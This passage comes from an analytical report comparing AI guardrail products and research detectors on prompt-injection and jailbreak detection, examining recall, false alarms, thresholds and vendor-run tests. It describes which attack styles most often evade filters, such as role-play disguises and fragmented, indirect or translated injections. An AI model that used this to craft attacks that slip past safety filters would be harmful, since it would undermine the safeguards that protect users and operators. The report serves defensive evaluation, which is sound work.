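Both tests used the products at or near their default settings, so a deliberately strict or lax threshold probably doesn't explain the gap. The language of the prompts might, since Wavestone took its prompts from Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets, and most public test sets are in English. The kind of attack may also matter, since Sendín concentrated on injection and policy bypass, and Wavestone doesn't break its malicious prompts down by kind. AWS could also have changed its filter between the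 two tests.

Another possibility is that the testers connected AWS's filter differently. If ML6 left out the tags that AWS's check for prompt attacks sometimes needs, AWS's recall would have dropped while the other vendors' results stayed the same. Sendín doesn't say whether ML6 used the tags, or which of AWS's two tiers it tested.

Wavestone then attacked the three cloud filters with Promptfoo, a program that generates attacks automatically. The attacks tried to obtain harmful content or private data, and each filter blocked between 95% and 97% of them. Prompts that passed the input filter went to Gemma 2, a small model from Google, and its answers then went through an output filter. If Wavestone counted Gemma's own refusals as blocks, the filters themselves blocked fewer attacks than these percentages suggest.

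A Dutch insurer should give more weight to Sendín's result, because his prompts resemble what its customers would write. An English-speaking insurer can't settle the matter from these two tests. GuardionAI, a vendor, also ranks AWS below Azure and Google in its *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, but it ranks its own product first. Wavestone's later article, *GenAI Guardrails*, again describes the three cloud filters as similar and advises buyers not to choose on detection scores alone.

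### What the strictest settings achieved

Unit 42 switched on every safety filter the three platforms offered and set each to its strictest level. Its 123 jailbreaks came from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and human judges had already seen each one succeed. The 1,000 harmless prompts included general knowledge questions, mathematics, requests to review code and innocent uses of words such as "kill".

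| | Jailbreaks blocked at input (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked at input (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Platform 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| Platform 3 | 114 (93%) | 131 (13.1%) |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 and 125 more harmless prompts. A company that switched from Platform 3 to Platform 2 would lose almost no protection and get rid of nearly all its false alarms. At least on these prompts, the two platforms differ mostly in quality rather than strictness. Sendín observes that better recall often reduces usability, which is true when a company tightens the threshold on one filter. Wavestone found the same when it tried each sensitivity level on the AWS and Google filters.

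How much those false alarms matter depends on the business. Mathematics questions caused 95 of Platform 3's 131 false alarms, which would be a serious problem for a homework assistant but might barely affect an insurer. Requests to review code set off false alarms on all three platforms.

The count for Platform 1 contains an error. Unit 42 reports that the platform's filter blocked 65 of the 123 jailbreaks and missed 51, which leaves seven unaccounted for. Even if the filter blocked those seven, its recall would be 59%, far below that of the other two platforms.

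Role play was the most common disguise among the jailbreaks that got through. It accounted for 42 of Platform 1's 51 misses, 10 of Platform 2's 11 and 7 of Platform 3's 9. Unit 42 concludes that role play is effective at fooling filters. That may be right, but Unit 42 doesn't report how many of the 123 jailbreaks used role play. If nine in ten did, these misses wouldn't show that role play works better than other disguises.

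Unit 42 also ran the 123 jailbreaks with the input filters switched off. The language model itself refused 109. Of the other 14, the output filters stopped 9 on Platform 1, 13 on Platform 2 and 8 on Platform 3. Elsewhere in the same article, Unit 42 reports only 2, 1 and 0 blocks, and it doesn't explain the difference. Neither set of figures is strong evidence, because the output filters had only 14 harmful answers to inspect.

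### Following Lakera and Azure from test to test

Lakera Guard and Microsoft's filters appear in several comparisons. For Wavestone's test, the table shows the lowest recall consistent with the F1 score.

| Filter | Test | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Palit and Woods, prompts alone | 50% | 6% |
| Lakera Guard | Palit and Woods, with the application's instructions | 71% | 14% |
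| Lakera Guard | Palit and Woods, public injection set | 71% | 1% |
| Lakera Guard | Waibl and colleagues, undisguised harmful requests | 90% | 20% |
| Lakera Guard | Waibl and colleagues, jailbreaks | 95% | 82% |
| Lakera Guard | Waibl and colleagues, prompt injections | 96% | 14% |
| Azure Prompt Shields | Palit and Woods, prompts alone | 36% | 7% |
| Azure Prompt Shields | Palit and Woods, with the application's instructions | 48% | 7% |
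| Azure Prompt Shields | Palit and Woods, public injection set | 39% | 0% |
| Prompt Shields and Content Safety | Sendín | 64% | 11% |
| Azure Content Safety | Wavestone | over 67% | 0% |
| Azure Content Safety | Waibl and colleagues, undisguised harmful requests | 53% | 2% |

Palit and Woods designed many of their attacks for four imaginary applications: a French translator, a personal finance assistant with access to bank details, a tool that turns questions into database queries, and a general chatbot. They tested each filter on the prompts alone and then with the application's instructions in front. Adding the instructions raised the number of attacks Lakera Guard caught from 190 to 269 out of 379, and the number of legitimate prompts it flagged from 7 to 17 out of 121. The increase in attacks caught was larger than the gap between Lakera and Azure on the prompts alone, so the text a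 developer sends to the filter can matter more than the choice of product.

The source of the attacks mattered even more. Some came from Garak and others from PromptMap, both public testing tools. Garak mostly produced well-known jailbreaks and encoded text, while PromptMap produced injections that included misspelt text and instructions to open outside web pages. When the filters also received the application's instructions, Lakera Guard caught all of the Garak attacks and 17% of the PromptMap attacks. Azure Prompt Shields caught 88% and 12%, and Calypso's filter caught 78% and none. Palit and Woods caution that these groups are small, but the differences are large and in the same direction for all three products. Each filter's overall recall, which ranged from 32% to 71%, therefore depends largely on how many prompts Palit and Woods took from each source.

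Lakera's 82% false positive rate on jailbreaks comes from harmless requests that Waibl and colleagues put in the same disguises as the harmful ones, such as role play, encodings and fake rules. They labelled these prompts benign because they judge a request's intent and ignore its form. Lakera's owner, Check Point, could reasonably object that a customer who disguises a question as a set of new system rules is trying to manipulate the assistant, whatever the question is. AWS takes that view of its pizza recipe example. The 82% is an average over three sets of prompts, with rates of 54%, 96% and 96%, and every benign prompt in one of those sets disguises the same sentence.

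In the row for undisguised requests, Lakera Guard flagged 20% of the 300 prompts that Waibl and colleagues chose. Definitions can't explain that rate, because the prompts were plainly harmless. The most likely cause is the filter's setting. The researchers tested Lakera's default configuration, and Check Point's default is the level it labels "paranoid". A customer could choose a more lenient level, but that would lower recall by an amount this test doesn't measure.

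Azure's results vary partly because the name refers to different products. Waibl and colleagues ran Azure's Content Safety text filter once and describe its scores as indicative. It detected 93% of the sexual content and 90% of the hate speech, but only 13% of the requests that threatened someone's privacy and 7% of those about hacking.

Waibl and colleagues also asked general-purpose language models whether each prompt was harmful. On jailbreaks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 91% and wrongly flagged 16%, a far more usable combination than Lakera Guard's at its default setting. It took 1.25 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.21 for Lakera, and cost about a dollar per 1,000 prompts. Lakera did better on prompt injections, catching 96% while the best general model caught 69%. PIGuard, a free detector, caught 92% with a false positive rate of 0.3%. The question may explain part of the general models'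 lower score, because they had to decide whether a prompt was harmful, and an injected instruction can be harmless in itself. Asking about injection instead might have narrowed the gap.

Lakera's scores have also risen over time. It caught 78% of disguised harmful prompts and 67% of undisguised ones in an earlier round of tests, the *BELLS Leaderboard* from CeSIA, the French AI safety centre where Mariaccia works. The newer figures are 95% and 90%, but the prompts changed as well as the product, so the rise doesn't prove that Lakera improved.

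Despite these differences, every commercial filter in the five comparisons missed some attacks, and the filters generally caught obvious attacks more easily than ones that depend on context. Sendín found that most products handled explicit attacks reasonably well but struggled with indirect intent and ambiguous language. The Dutch word for "how", for example, is "hoe", which can trigger a filter trained on English insults.

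### Products without an outside score

Palit and Woods searched for guardrails in August 2024 and found 13, nine of them proprietary. They asked the proprietary vendors for a trial or limited access, but only four of the nine offered a free trial, and most did not take part. The results cover all four open-source tools and three proprietary ones, although the paper's discussion of its limitations gives the number of proprietary tools as four.

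A vendor's failure to reply is weak evidence of a poor product, because the vendor may have no staff to spare for an academic test. But the published scores cover only vendors that were willing to allow outside testing, and the other products could be better or worse. Two of the three proprietary filters, Lakera's and Calypso's, have since changed owners, so the Edinburgh figures describe earlier versions.

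Even the best-known products have had little independent testing. Only Sendín's comparison names Cisco AI Defense, so the product's first place is based on one Dutch dataset. None of the five groups reports a result for F5 AI Guardrails under that name, so buyers have only the test that F5 commissioned.

Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to fill. CeSIA's *BELLS-O* documents the newest comparison, and the software behind it already has connectors for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Azure Prompt Shields and NeuralTrust's filter, although the paper's leaderboards include none of them. Anyone with accounts at those companies could run the same prompts through their filters. The software is free for noncommercial use, but an insurer testing its own suppliers might need a commercial licence from CeSIA.

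## How the tester and the method change a product's score

Three guardrail vendors have compared their own filters with rival products, and each vendor's filter won. GuardionAI's *Prompt Security Leaderboard* compares four filters on 30 kinds of attack. NeuralTrust's July 2026 test used 21,600 prompts in nine languages, and half of the prompts were jailbreaks. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their Beijing employer's filter, DKnownAI Guard, against three competitors on 1,018 prompts from eight public datasets.

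The table compares their results with those of Sendín, whose company sells no filter. Each cell gives the recall, with the false positive rate in brackets. NeuralTrust tested AWS's filter at three settings, and the table shows the results from the most sensitive one.

| Tester | AWS | Azure | Google | Lakera | Tester's own filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sendín | 32.7% (6.9%) | 63.8% (10.9%) | 84.6% (15.5%) | – | none |
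| GuardionAI | 5.7% (0.3%) | 27.9% (2.4%) | 10.7% (4.7%) | – | 84.6% (16.3%) |
| NeuralTrust | 74.1% (0.0%) | 33.0% (0.0%) | – | – | 92.0% (2.3%) |
| Li and colleagues | 87.2% (10.2%) | 83.9% (14.5%) | – | 95.3% (12.7%) | 96.5% (9.6%) |

AWS's filter caught about one in eighteen attacks in GuardionAI's test and almost seven in eight in Li and colleagues' test. Google's filter caught about one in nine in GuardionAI's test and more than five in six in Sendín's. The products' ranking also changes, with Azure well ahead of AWS in the first two rows and behind it in the other two.

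### What moves the numbers

NeuralTrust publishes enough detail to compare some possible causes of differences in scores. It ran the same prompts through the same products in the same month, so differences within its results can't come from a new product version or a different tester.

| What varies | AWS recall | Azure recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 65% (Catalan) to 79% (French) | 25% (Turkish) to 46% (English) |
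| Sensitivity setting | 45% to 74% | only one setting |
| Kind of attack | 40% to 98% | 0% to 70% |

In these results, the kind of attack affected scores far more than the language did. AWS caught 98% of attempts to extract the owner's hidden instructions but only 40% of attacks written as template-like fragments. A tester could give AWS almost any score between those figures by changing the proportions of the two, without mislabelling any prompts. On a test made up only of extraction attempts, AWS would have finished one point behind NeuralTrust's own filter, which caught 99%.

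Azure scored 0% on the attacks that NeuralTrust classes as indirect. Microsoft has a separate check for documents and other outside material. If NeuralTrust sent these prompts only to the check for the user's own words, the score is weak evidence of how Azure handles an invoice that contains an attack.

The testers' choice of filters probably also explains much of the gap between AWS's lowest and highest scores. GuardionAI switched on only the filters for injection and jailbreaks. Li and colleagues counted a prompt as blocked if any of AWS's content filters fired, including those for hate, violence, insults, sexual content and misconduct. Several of their eight datasets consist largely of requests for harmful content, which the extra filters are designed to catch.

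GuardionAI also included conversations that begin innocently and become harmful over several turns. Google's Model Armor evaluates each prompt without the conversation history, which puts it at a disadvantage on these attacks. GuardionAI doesn't say how many prompts it used or whether it counted each such conversation as one attack or several.

Settings differed even within a single comparison. Li and colleagues counted any Azure severity score above zero as a detection, the strictest threshold on the scale. For Lakera Guard, they counted only the two highest confidence levels, which is much more lenient than Lakera's default. Lakera still had the second-highest recall.

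Labelling also affects the score. The makers of the eight datasets had labelled all their prompts as malicious or harmful, but Li and colleagues reviewed the 1,018 they had drawn and decided that 166 posed no real threat. Those 166 are the only legitimate prompts in the test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that false positive rates are much higher on such borderline prompts than on ordinary ones, so an insurer can't use their rates of 10% to 15% to predict how many customers a filter would turn away.

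The effect of product versions is harder to judge because GuardionAI gives no date for its test and none of the three vendors names the AWS tier it used. GuardionAI's figure for AWS is so low that a setup error is also possible, such as omitting the tags that AWS's prompt-attack filter sometimes needs.

### Three vendors, three wins

A vendor can win its own test fairly by specialising, and the value of that to a buyer depends on whether the buyer's needs match the vendor's focus. NeuralTrust trains its filters on several European languages and tests them on those languages. In Catalan, it caught 92% of jailbreaks while AWS caught 65%. In English, the gap was smaller, at 92% against 78%. An insurer in Barcelona could therefore benefit more from NeuralTrust's lead than an insurer whose customers write only in English.

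A comparison can also be biased, meaning that its design gives the vendor's filter an advantage that no customer will get. The clearest example is comparing filters at different false-positive rates. GuardionAI's filter, ModernGuard, wrongly flagged 16.3% of legitimate prompts, while its three rivals flagged between 0.3% and 4.7%. A filter that flagged 16.3% of all messages at random would catch 16.3% of the attacks, which is more than AWS or Google caught on this set.

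GuardionAI ranks the filters by F1, which favours filters that flag too readily when most of the test prompts are attacks. About 59% of GuardionAI's prompts were attacks, judging by its published rates. With that mix, a filter that flagged every prompt would score 0.74. ModernGuard scored 0.86, Azure 0.43, Google 0.19 and AWS 0.11. If only 1% of the prompts were attacks and the filters' recall and false positive rates stayed the same, Azure would rank first with 0.15 and ModernGuard would score 0.09.

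The threshold probably doesn't explain all of ModernGuard's lead, though. In NeuralTrust's test, moving AWS from its middle setting to its most sensitive one added only seven points of recall. ModernGuard may well be better at recognising the attacks that GuardionAI chose.

NeuralTrust compared the products at different false positive rates, although it presents the rates as matched. Its own filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of 10,800 legitimate prompts, or about 250. AWS and Azure each flagged 0.0% after rounding, which means five prompts at most. AWS reports only a few levels of confidence and Azure only a yes or no, so NeuralTrust couldn't make them flag more prompts. It could have set its own filter to flag fewer, but the lowest false positive rate it reports for any setting is 2.1%.

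The difference matters more in live use than in the test. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them attacks, and the filters perform as they did in NeuralTrust's test.

| | Attacks caught (of 100) | Legitimate messages flagged (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | 92 | about 228 |
| AWS, most sensitive setting | 74 | 5 at most |

NeuralTrust catches 18 more attacks but raises more than 200 extra false alarms. Some insurers would accept that trade-off, but they would not learn of it from the headline, an 18-point lead "at matched false-positive rates".

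NeuralTrust reports some results that are unfavourable to its own filter. AWS (97%) and Azure (98%) both beat it (94%) on insults based on identity. NeuralTrust leads AWS by only three points on role play, and most of its overall advantage comes from fragmented, indirect and translated attacks. One would expect this pattern from a specialised product, but NeuralTrust also decided which attacks belong in each group.

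Li and colleagues reported a smaller advantage for DKnownAI Guard, which caught 822 of 852 attacks, while Lakera Guard caught 812. Of the 166 legitimate prompts, DKnownAI let through 150 and AWS let through 149, so one disputed label could erase DKnownAI's lead. Li and colleagues say they labelled the prompts before sending them to the filters, which is the right order. But people who build a filter tend to share the definition of an attack built into it, and the paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed. With margins this small, another random sample from the same datasets could plausibly change the ranking.

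The results for the losing products are in some ways more informative, because a vendor has little reason to flatter a competitor. Lakera scored 95.3% in a rival's test, close to the 95% and 96% that Waibl and colleagues found on disguised attacks. Someone other than the vendor would have to choose the prompts to show how much of a winner's lead comes from specialisation.

### One threshold or many

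*GuardNet* (2026) tests a detector built from several small neural networks. In one case, changing only the detector's threshold raised its F1 score from 0.77 to 0.92, although the detector was no better at telling attacks from ordinary text. The paper warns against choosing the threshold on the final test set, because the score then depends on knowing the correct answers, which no customer would have.

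In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) criticise two common practices: some developers choose a new threshold for each dataset, and some publish a score without its operating point. Both authors are from Constellation Network and have an interest in the matter because they are evaluating their own detector, Gate. Their paper still shows clearly how a threshold can change a ranking, partly because the change is sometimes to Gate's disadvantage.

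The paper reports results for Gate on 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets, with the same threshold for all of them. It gives results for two choices of that threshold, one with the best F1 at a false positive rate of no more than 1% and one with the best F1 at any false positive rate. The counts below are estimates that assume about 73% of the prompts are attacks, which follows from the paper's score for flagging every prompt.

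| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Attacks missed | Legitimate prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% false positives | 95.4% | 1.0% | 0.974 | about 410 | about 33 |
| Best F1 | 98.9% | 4.2% | 0.987 | about 100 | about 137 |

Both rows accurately describe the same detector. The row with the higher F1 has four times as many false alarms, which readers would not see if a vendor published only that F1 score.

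Results on single datasets change much more. Goehausen and Sousa used 125 prompts from BIPIA, a set of indirect prompt injections. Gate scored 0.80 and ranked seventh of sixteen at the common threshold, which was too strict for this dataset. With a threshold chosen for BIPIA alone, it scored 0.92, above the best rival's 0.88, and still flagged none of the legitimate prompts. An insurer can't make the same adjustment because its messages aren't labelled with the public dataset they resemble.

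On ILION-Bench, another of the 16 sets, whether Gate beats Lakera Guard depends on the threshold. At the common threshold, Gate scored 0.75 and Lakera scored 0.81, but Lakera also wrongly flagged 29.5% of the legitimate prompts. When Goehausen and Sousa loosened Gate to the same false positive rate, it scored 0.84. Matching the rates is the fairer way to compare how well the detectors separate attacks from ordinary text. But the insurer can't tell from this comparison how either product would perform at a setting customers would tolerate, because few businesses could block three in ten legitimate prompts.

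Goehausen and Sousa point out that the Lakera figure comes from the developer of a competing system, and that Lakera advertises a false positive rate as low as 0.1% to 0.2%, measured on its own benchmark with settings adjusted for each customer. Both figures could be right, because they were measured at quite different settings and on quite different text.

*Gate AI* has some of the problems it describes. For the matched comparisons, Goehausen and Sousa chose Gate's threshold using the same prompts they then scored. They call this "double-dipping" and concede that it slightly inflates Gate's results. They also leave out matches that would lower Gate's score, except those with Lakera, and they drop the matched comparison entirely if every match would lower it. For three datasets, nobody had published Lakera's false positive rate, so they assumed it was 1%.

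Gate has two further advantages. It was trained on other prompts from the same datasets, and it was compared with old versions of its rivals, because Goehausen and Sousa copied the rivals' scores from published papers instead of retesting the products. Some of the Lakera figures, for example, come from Palit and Woods, who looked for products to test in August 2024.

These problems are hard to avoid because few published results include a false positive rate. In the results that Goehausen and Sousa collected, F1 and recall were the most common measures and the false positive rate was the rarest.

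*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of detectors for prompt injection, handles the problem more cautiously. For the detectors its authors control, it chooses each threshold on a separate set of prompts and fixes it before the final test. It compares recall and F1 only among detectors in the same group, because a difference between groups may come from the choice of threshold.

*PIDS-Bench* prefers to compare groups by the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen legitimate prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

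ROC-AUC gives equal weight to every false positive rate, including rates that no business would accept. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that the detectors with the best threshold-free scores were not always the best at low false positive rates, so it also reports recall at fixed, low false positive rates. That is closer to what the insurer needs to know. Outsiders can't always calculate either measure for a commercial filter, because both require the filter's underlying scores and some products, such as Azure Prompt Shields, return only a yes or a no.

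### The test that F5 paid for

F5 "engaged" SecureIQLab, a testing laboratory in Austin, Texas, to attack F5 AI Guardrails with 19,679 payloads in ten categories. The filter blocked 19,356 and missed 323, which gives the 98.36% block rate that F5 advertises.

F5 says it had no part in designing the test, which would mean the laboratory chose the categories. As the client, F5 chose which product to submit, and the test included no competitors. F5 also chose which results to put in its summaries. They give scores for six of the ten categories, from 95.7% for unsafe output to 99.72% for toxic output. If all ten categories were the same size, the other four would average about 97.9%, so F5 doesn't seem to have left out a very low score.

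The missing false positive rate is a bigger gap. F5's summaries of this test mention only attacks, not legitimate prompts. SecureIQLab knows how to measure false positives, since the test plan it published in the same month includes them. A buyer considering F5's product should ask for the rate and for the settings that produced both numbers.

A second SecureIQLab test shows how much the method matters even when the product and the laboratory stay the same. SecureIQLab ran F5 AI Guardrails together with F5's web application firewall, using about 40 test cases with some 2,000 payloads, both attacks and legitimate traffic. The combination blocked 95% of prompt injections, compared with 99.33% for the guardrail alone in the first test, so the share that got through was more than seven times as high (5% compared with 0.67%). Adding a firewall shouldn't let more attacks through, so the cause is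 presumably a different set of attacks or a different configuration.

The second test, unlike the first, also measured how much AI Guardrails adds to F5's firewall. The firewall stopped 19% of the attacks aimed at language models without AI Guardrails and 97% with it. Vendors seldom provide such direct evidence of what one layer adds to another, though it too comes from F5's own account.

### SecureIQLab's programme and the AMTSO standard

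SecureIQLab is also preparing a comparison that no vendor commissioned. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists 32 scenarios. Eight concern the text going into the application, thirteen concern the answers coming out, and three concern the documents it retrieves. The other eight test for false alarms. One of these gives the filter a sixteen-digit number that isn't a payment card number, much like an insurer's claim number.

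SecureIQLab claims in *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) that no independent method existed before its own, but Palit and Woods had published their comparison the year before. SecureIQLab's test would still be the first independent one on this scale from a commercial laboratory, and its plan is unusually detailed.

Products earn credit for logging attacks as well as blocking them. A product gets full marks for an attack it blocks and logs, 75% for blocking without logging, 25% for logging without blocking, and nothing for doing neither. If one filter blocks 90 of 100 attacks and logs none, and another blocks 80 and logs all 100, the first scores 67.5 and the second scores 85 before any weighting. A security team might agree with that ranking, because it can't investigate attacks it doesn't know about. But a reader who mistook the scores for recall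 would wrongly conclude that the second filter blocks more attacks.

SecureIQLab plans to use each vendor's recommended default settings. This is fair to buyers who never change the defaults, and it stops vendors from tuning their products for the test. Some defaults are stricter than others, but the false alarm scenarios should help reveal that.

SecureIQLab's test plan follows a standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). Under that standard, SecureIQLab promises to announce the test publicly, treat all products equally, and disclose its funding, its conflicts of interest and any known imbalance in the design. It may charge vendors that take part, but it can't charge a vendor merely because its product is tested.

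In SecureIQLab's (2026) announcement about an earlier test of cloud firewalls, AMTSO's chief operating officer, John Hawes, said buyers should first ask whether the tester applied the method equally to every product, and that the standard exists to address that question. The standard doesn't cover whether the attacks are realistic or whether the scoring makes sense. SecureIQLab alone is responsible for the content of its plan.

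SecureIQLab's withdrawal rules make it harder for vendors to keep a test secret. A vendor can withdraw only if its product is out of scope or not yet generally available, or if SecureIQLab decides that publication wouldn't serve the public. If a vendor withdraws after the test, SecureIQLab will list its product as "Tested, not published", so readers will know that a test took place, which they wouldn't if a client shelved a test it had commissioned.

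SecureIQLab says it is funding the comparison itself, but it sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing, and a vendor with a poor score is unlikely to buy that right. F5, which paid for the earlier test, is among the 18 vendors under consideration. SecureIQLab has, however, published poor results before. In its self-funded test of twelve cloud firewalls, security scores ranged from 36.3% to 98.5%.

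The list of 18 includes Google's Model Armor, Check Point's Lakera and products from Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare and Akamai. It leaves out AWS, Microsoft and Cisco, so the programme won't settle the dispute over AWS's recall even if it goes to plan.

AMTSO's public entry for the test, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), lists 20 July 2026 as the publication date. No comparative results seem to have appeared by early October.

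### NSS Labs and its supporters

NSS Labs has a similar programme, and its work on other products suggests what an NSS Labs guardrail report might contain. *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (NSS Labs, 2026) gives a cloud security service an overall security score of 98.85%. It also reports that the service wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 legitimate samples, and it specifies the exact version and that the test used the recommended or default configuration. F5's summaries of its guardrail test don't give the number of legitimate samples wrongly blocked, the exact version or the configuration.

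In April 2026 NSS Labs released its method for testing "AI protection systems", its name for guardrails and related products. The method covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data leakage, accuracy in enforcing policy, and control of tool calls. It uses hundreds of thousands of attack variations, and NSS Labs doesn't show vendors all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder for them to train their filters on the test. The lead partner is Keysight Technologies, which supplies equipment and environments for testing networks.

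NSS Labs plans to test each product only on the features that its vendor documents, and it doesn't intend to name a single winner. A filter would presumably skip the tool-call tests if its vendor doesn't claim that it controls tool calls. This keeps specialised products from failing at tasks they weren't built for, but two products' overall scores may cover different tests, so a buyer would have to compare them area by area.

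According to *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026), an NSS Labs white paper supported by F5, AWS and Microsoft argues that many companies' AI systems fail basic guardrail tests. The white paper encourages buyers to ask who tested a vendor's controls, how, and under what conditions.

All three supporters sell products that such a test would evaluate, and they had a chance to influence what counts as a good test. Their involvement has benefits too, because people who run guardrails for thousands of customers know which attacks arrive and which settings customers use. The white paper is also separate from the test method, and NSS Labs invited both vendors and their customers to comment on the method. The three companies' support would be more worrying if the tests turned out to omit things their products do badly, such as taking earlier turns in a conversation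 into account, which Model Armor doesn't do. Nobody can check that yet, since NSS Labs doesn't appear to have published any guardrail results.

### Nine perfect scores out of twelve

SecureIQLab has published one comparison in 2026 that includes attacks on language models. It tested cloud web application firewalls, which inspect traffic to a company's websites and interfaces for known kinds of attack and are not mainly guardrails. SecureIQLab says it paid for the test itself and that no vendor influenced it.

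SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks* reports that nine of the twelve products scored 100% for blocking prompt injection, while the lowest score was 35%. On unsafe handling of a model's output, the products averaged 99.4%.

Nine firewalls stopped every prompt injection in SecureIQLab's test, but no specialised filter in the outside comparisons caught every attack. It's more likely that the test contained mostly easy-to-recognise attacks than that the nine firewalls can stop every injection. SecureIQLab's announcement doesn't give the number of injection attempts or list the products that had a separate AI filter switched on. Without its guardrail, F5's firewall blocked only 19% of attacks on language models, so having such a filter on or off could greatly change a product's score. A buyer can use the test to identify the three weaker products, but not to choose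 among the top nine.

The check for false alarms has a similar limit. SecureIQLab sent each product 35 legitimate prompts intended for a language model and scored them separately from the other 1,452 legitimate requests. A firewall that blocks 8% of such prompts would still have about a 5% chance (0.92³⁵) of letting all 35 through, so a perfect result can't reliably rule out a false-alarm rate that high.

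On the ordinary web requests, where the sample was large enough to be useful, four products raised no false alarms and one wrongly blocked 275 of the 1,452 requests (18.9%). SecureIQLab leaves the language model results out of each product's overall score, so an insurer that bought the firewall with the best overall score could get the one that stopped 35% of prompt injections.

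## Legitimate requests blocked, and scores that do not carry over to new data

Cisco's filter had the best F1 in Sendín's Dutch comparison, with a recall of 84.3% and a false positive rate of 8.9%. More than a third of the prompts in that test were attacks. Attacks probably make up a far smaller share of an insurer's live traffic, and the filter would then flag many more legitimate prompts than attacks.

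### When one request in a hundred is an attack

Suppose the insurer's assistant receives 100,000 requests, 1% of them attacks, and the filter performs as it did in Sendín's test. The true share of attacks will differ between businesses. The filter catches 843 of the 1,000 attacks, misses 157, and flags 8,811 of the 99,000 legitimate requests. Precision is 843 / (843 + 8,811), or 8.7%, compared with 85% in the test.

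A short formula explains the drop. Let r be the recall, f the false positive rate and p the share of requests that are attacks. Out of N requests, the filter flags r × p × N attacks and f × (1 − p) × N legitimate requests. The N cancels out:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Dividing the first count by the second gives the number of true alarms for each false one:

true alarms / false alarms = (r / f) × (p / (1 − p))

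The factor r / f depends on the filter and its threshold, and is about 9.5 for Cisco's filter. The factor p / (1 − p) depends only on the traffic. It was 0.59 in Sendín's test and is about 0.01 when 1% of requests are attacks. In the test, the filter therefore raised more than five true alarms for each false one. In the insurer's traffic, it would raise more than ten false alarms for each true one.

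| Share of 100,000 requests that are attacks | Attacks caught | Legitimate requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37%, as in Sendín's test | 31,191 | 5,607 | 85% |
| 10% | 8,430 | 8,010 | 51% |
| 1% | 843 | 8,811 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 84 | 8,891 | 0.9% |

If 1% of requests were attacks, the other three filters in that comparison would have lower precision, at 5.6% for Azure, 5.2% for Google and 4.6% for AWS.

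Cisco quotes the 85% precision in its own account of the benchmark and says that a guardrail with high recall but poor precision is "an availability problem". That is a reasonable standard, but precision measured on a test set where 37% of prompts are attacks can't show whether a product meets it. AWS's F1 was low because it missed two-thirds of the attacks, and would have been only 0.49 even with no false alarms. Cisco blames false alarms for the low F1 of an unnamed rival whose figures match AWS's, but AWS flagged fewer legitimate prompts than Cisco did.

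Precision matters most to the staff who review the alarms. They would read more than ten harmless messages for every attack, and people who see mostly false alarms tend to stop reading carefully. If the filter blocks requests automatically, the false positive rate matters more, because it would block 8.9% of legitimate requests no matter how rare attacks are.

Suppose the insurer insists on a false positive rate of 1%. The filter could then flag at most 990 of the 99,000 legitimate requests, about a ninth as many as before. Even if recall stayed at Cisco's 84.3%, precision would be only 46%. To get precision back to 85% at that recall, the insurer would need a false positive rate of about 0.15%. In *PIDS-Bench*, the best model flagged just over 1% of harmless prompts on familiar data, which implies a similar precision of 43% when one request in 100 is an attack, but only 7% when one in 1,000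 is.

A stricter threshold would also lower recall, but Sendín reports only one operating point for Cisco, so we can't tell by how much. To be 95% sure that the false positive rate is below 1%, a buyer would have to test about 300 legitimate requests and get no false alarms.

### Harmless questions that resemble attacks

The calculation assumes a constant false positive rate, but the rate can change a great deal when the text changes. For *PIDS-Bench*, researchers at Kookmin University trained three detectors: one that weighs words and word pairs, and two small neural language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. All three had F1 scores above 0.96 on new prompts from the same sources as their training data.

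The researchers then gave the detectors 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system instructions and the behaviour of AI models. They selected 872 by topic from public collections of questions and conversations, and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks as closely as possible.

| Detector | F1 on familiar data | Public prompts flagged | Specially written prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based model | 0.966 | 46% | 33% |
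| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46% | 48% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31% | 48% |

The detector that scored best on familiar data flagged almost a third of the harmless public prompts. Mislabelled attacks can't explain rates this high, because a second person labelled a sample of 200 harmless prompts without seeing the first person's labels, and the two disagreed on only one.

The word-based model's weights are readable and suggest a possible cause. The words that count most towards an attack include "tool", "internal", "disregard", "guidelines" and "hidden". Many injected instructions contain words like these, but so would a claim for stolen tools or hidden water damage. One such word usually wouldn't be enough to flag a message. The researchers suspect that the two neural models rely on similar cues but haven't tested this.

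No threshold the researchers tried, from 0 to 1, kept any detector's F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the harmless public prompts. They trained each neural model five times with different random starting points. With F1 at 0.95 or more, the lowest average share of harmless prompts flagged was 23% for DeBERTa, 24% for the word-based model and 28% for DistilBERT. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 63% of the harmless prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32% a score of 0.9 or more. A threshold high enough to let the high-scoring harmless prompts through would also let through many attacks.

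A company can block fewer harmless prompts if it accepts missing more attacks. DistilBERT could get its false positive rate below 10% on the full set of harmless prompts, but only when recall fell to 79% and the researchers chose the threshold using the correct answers.

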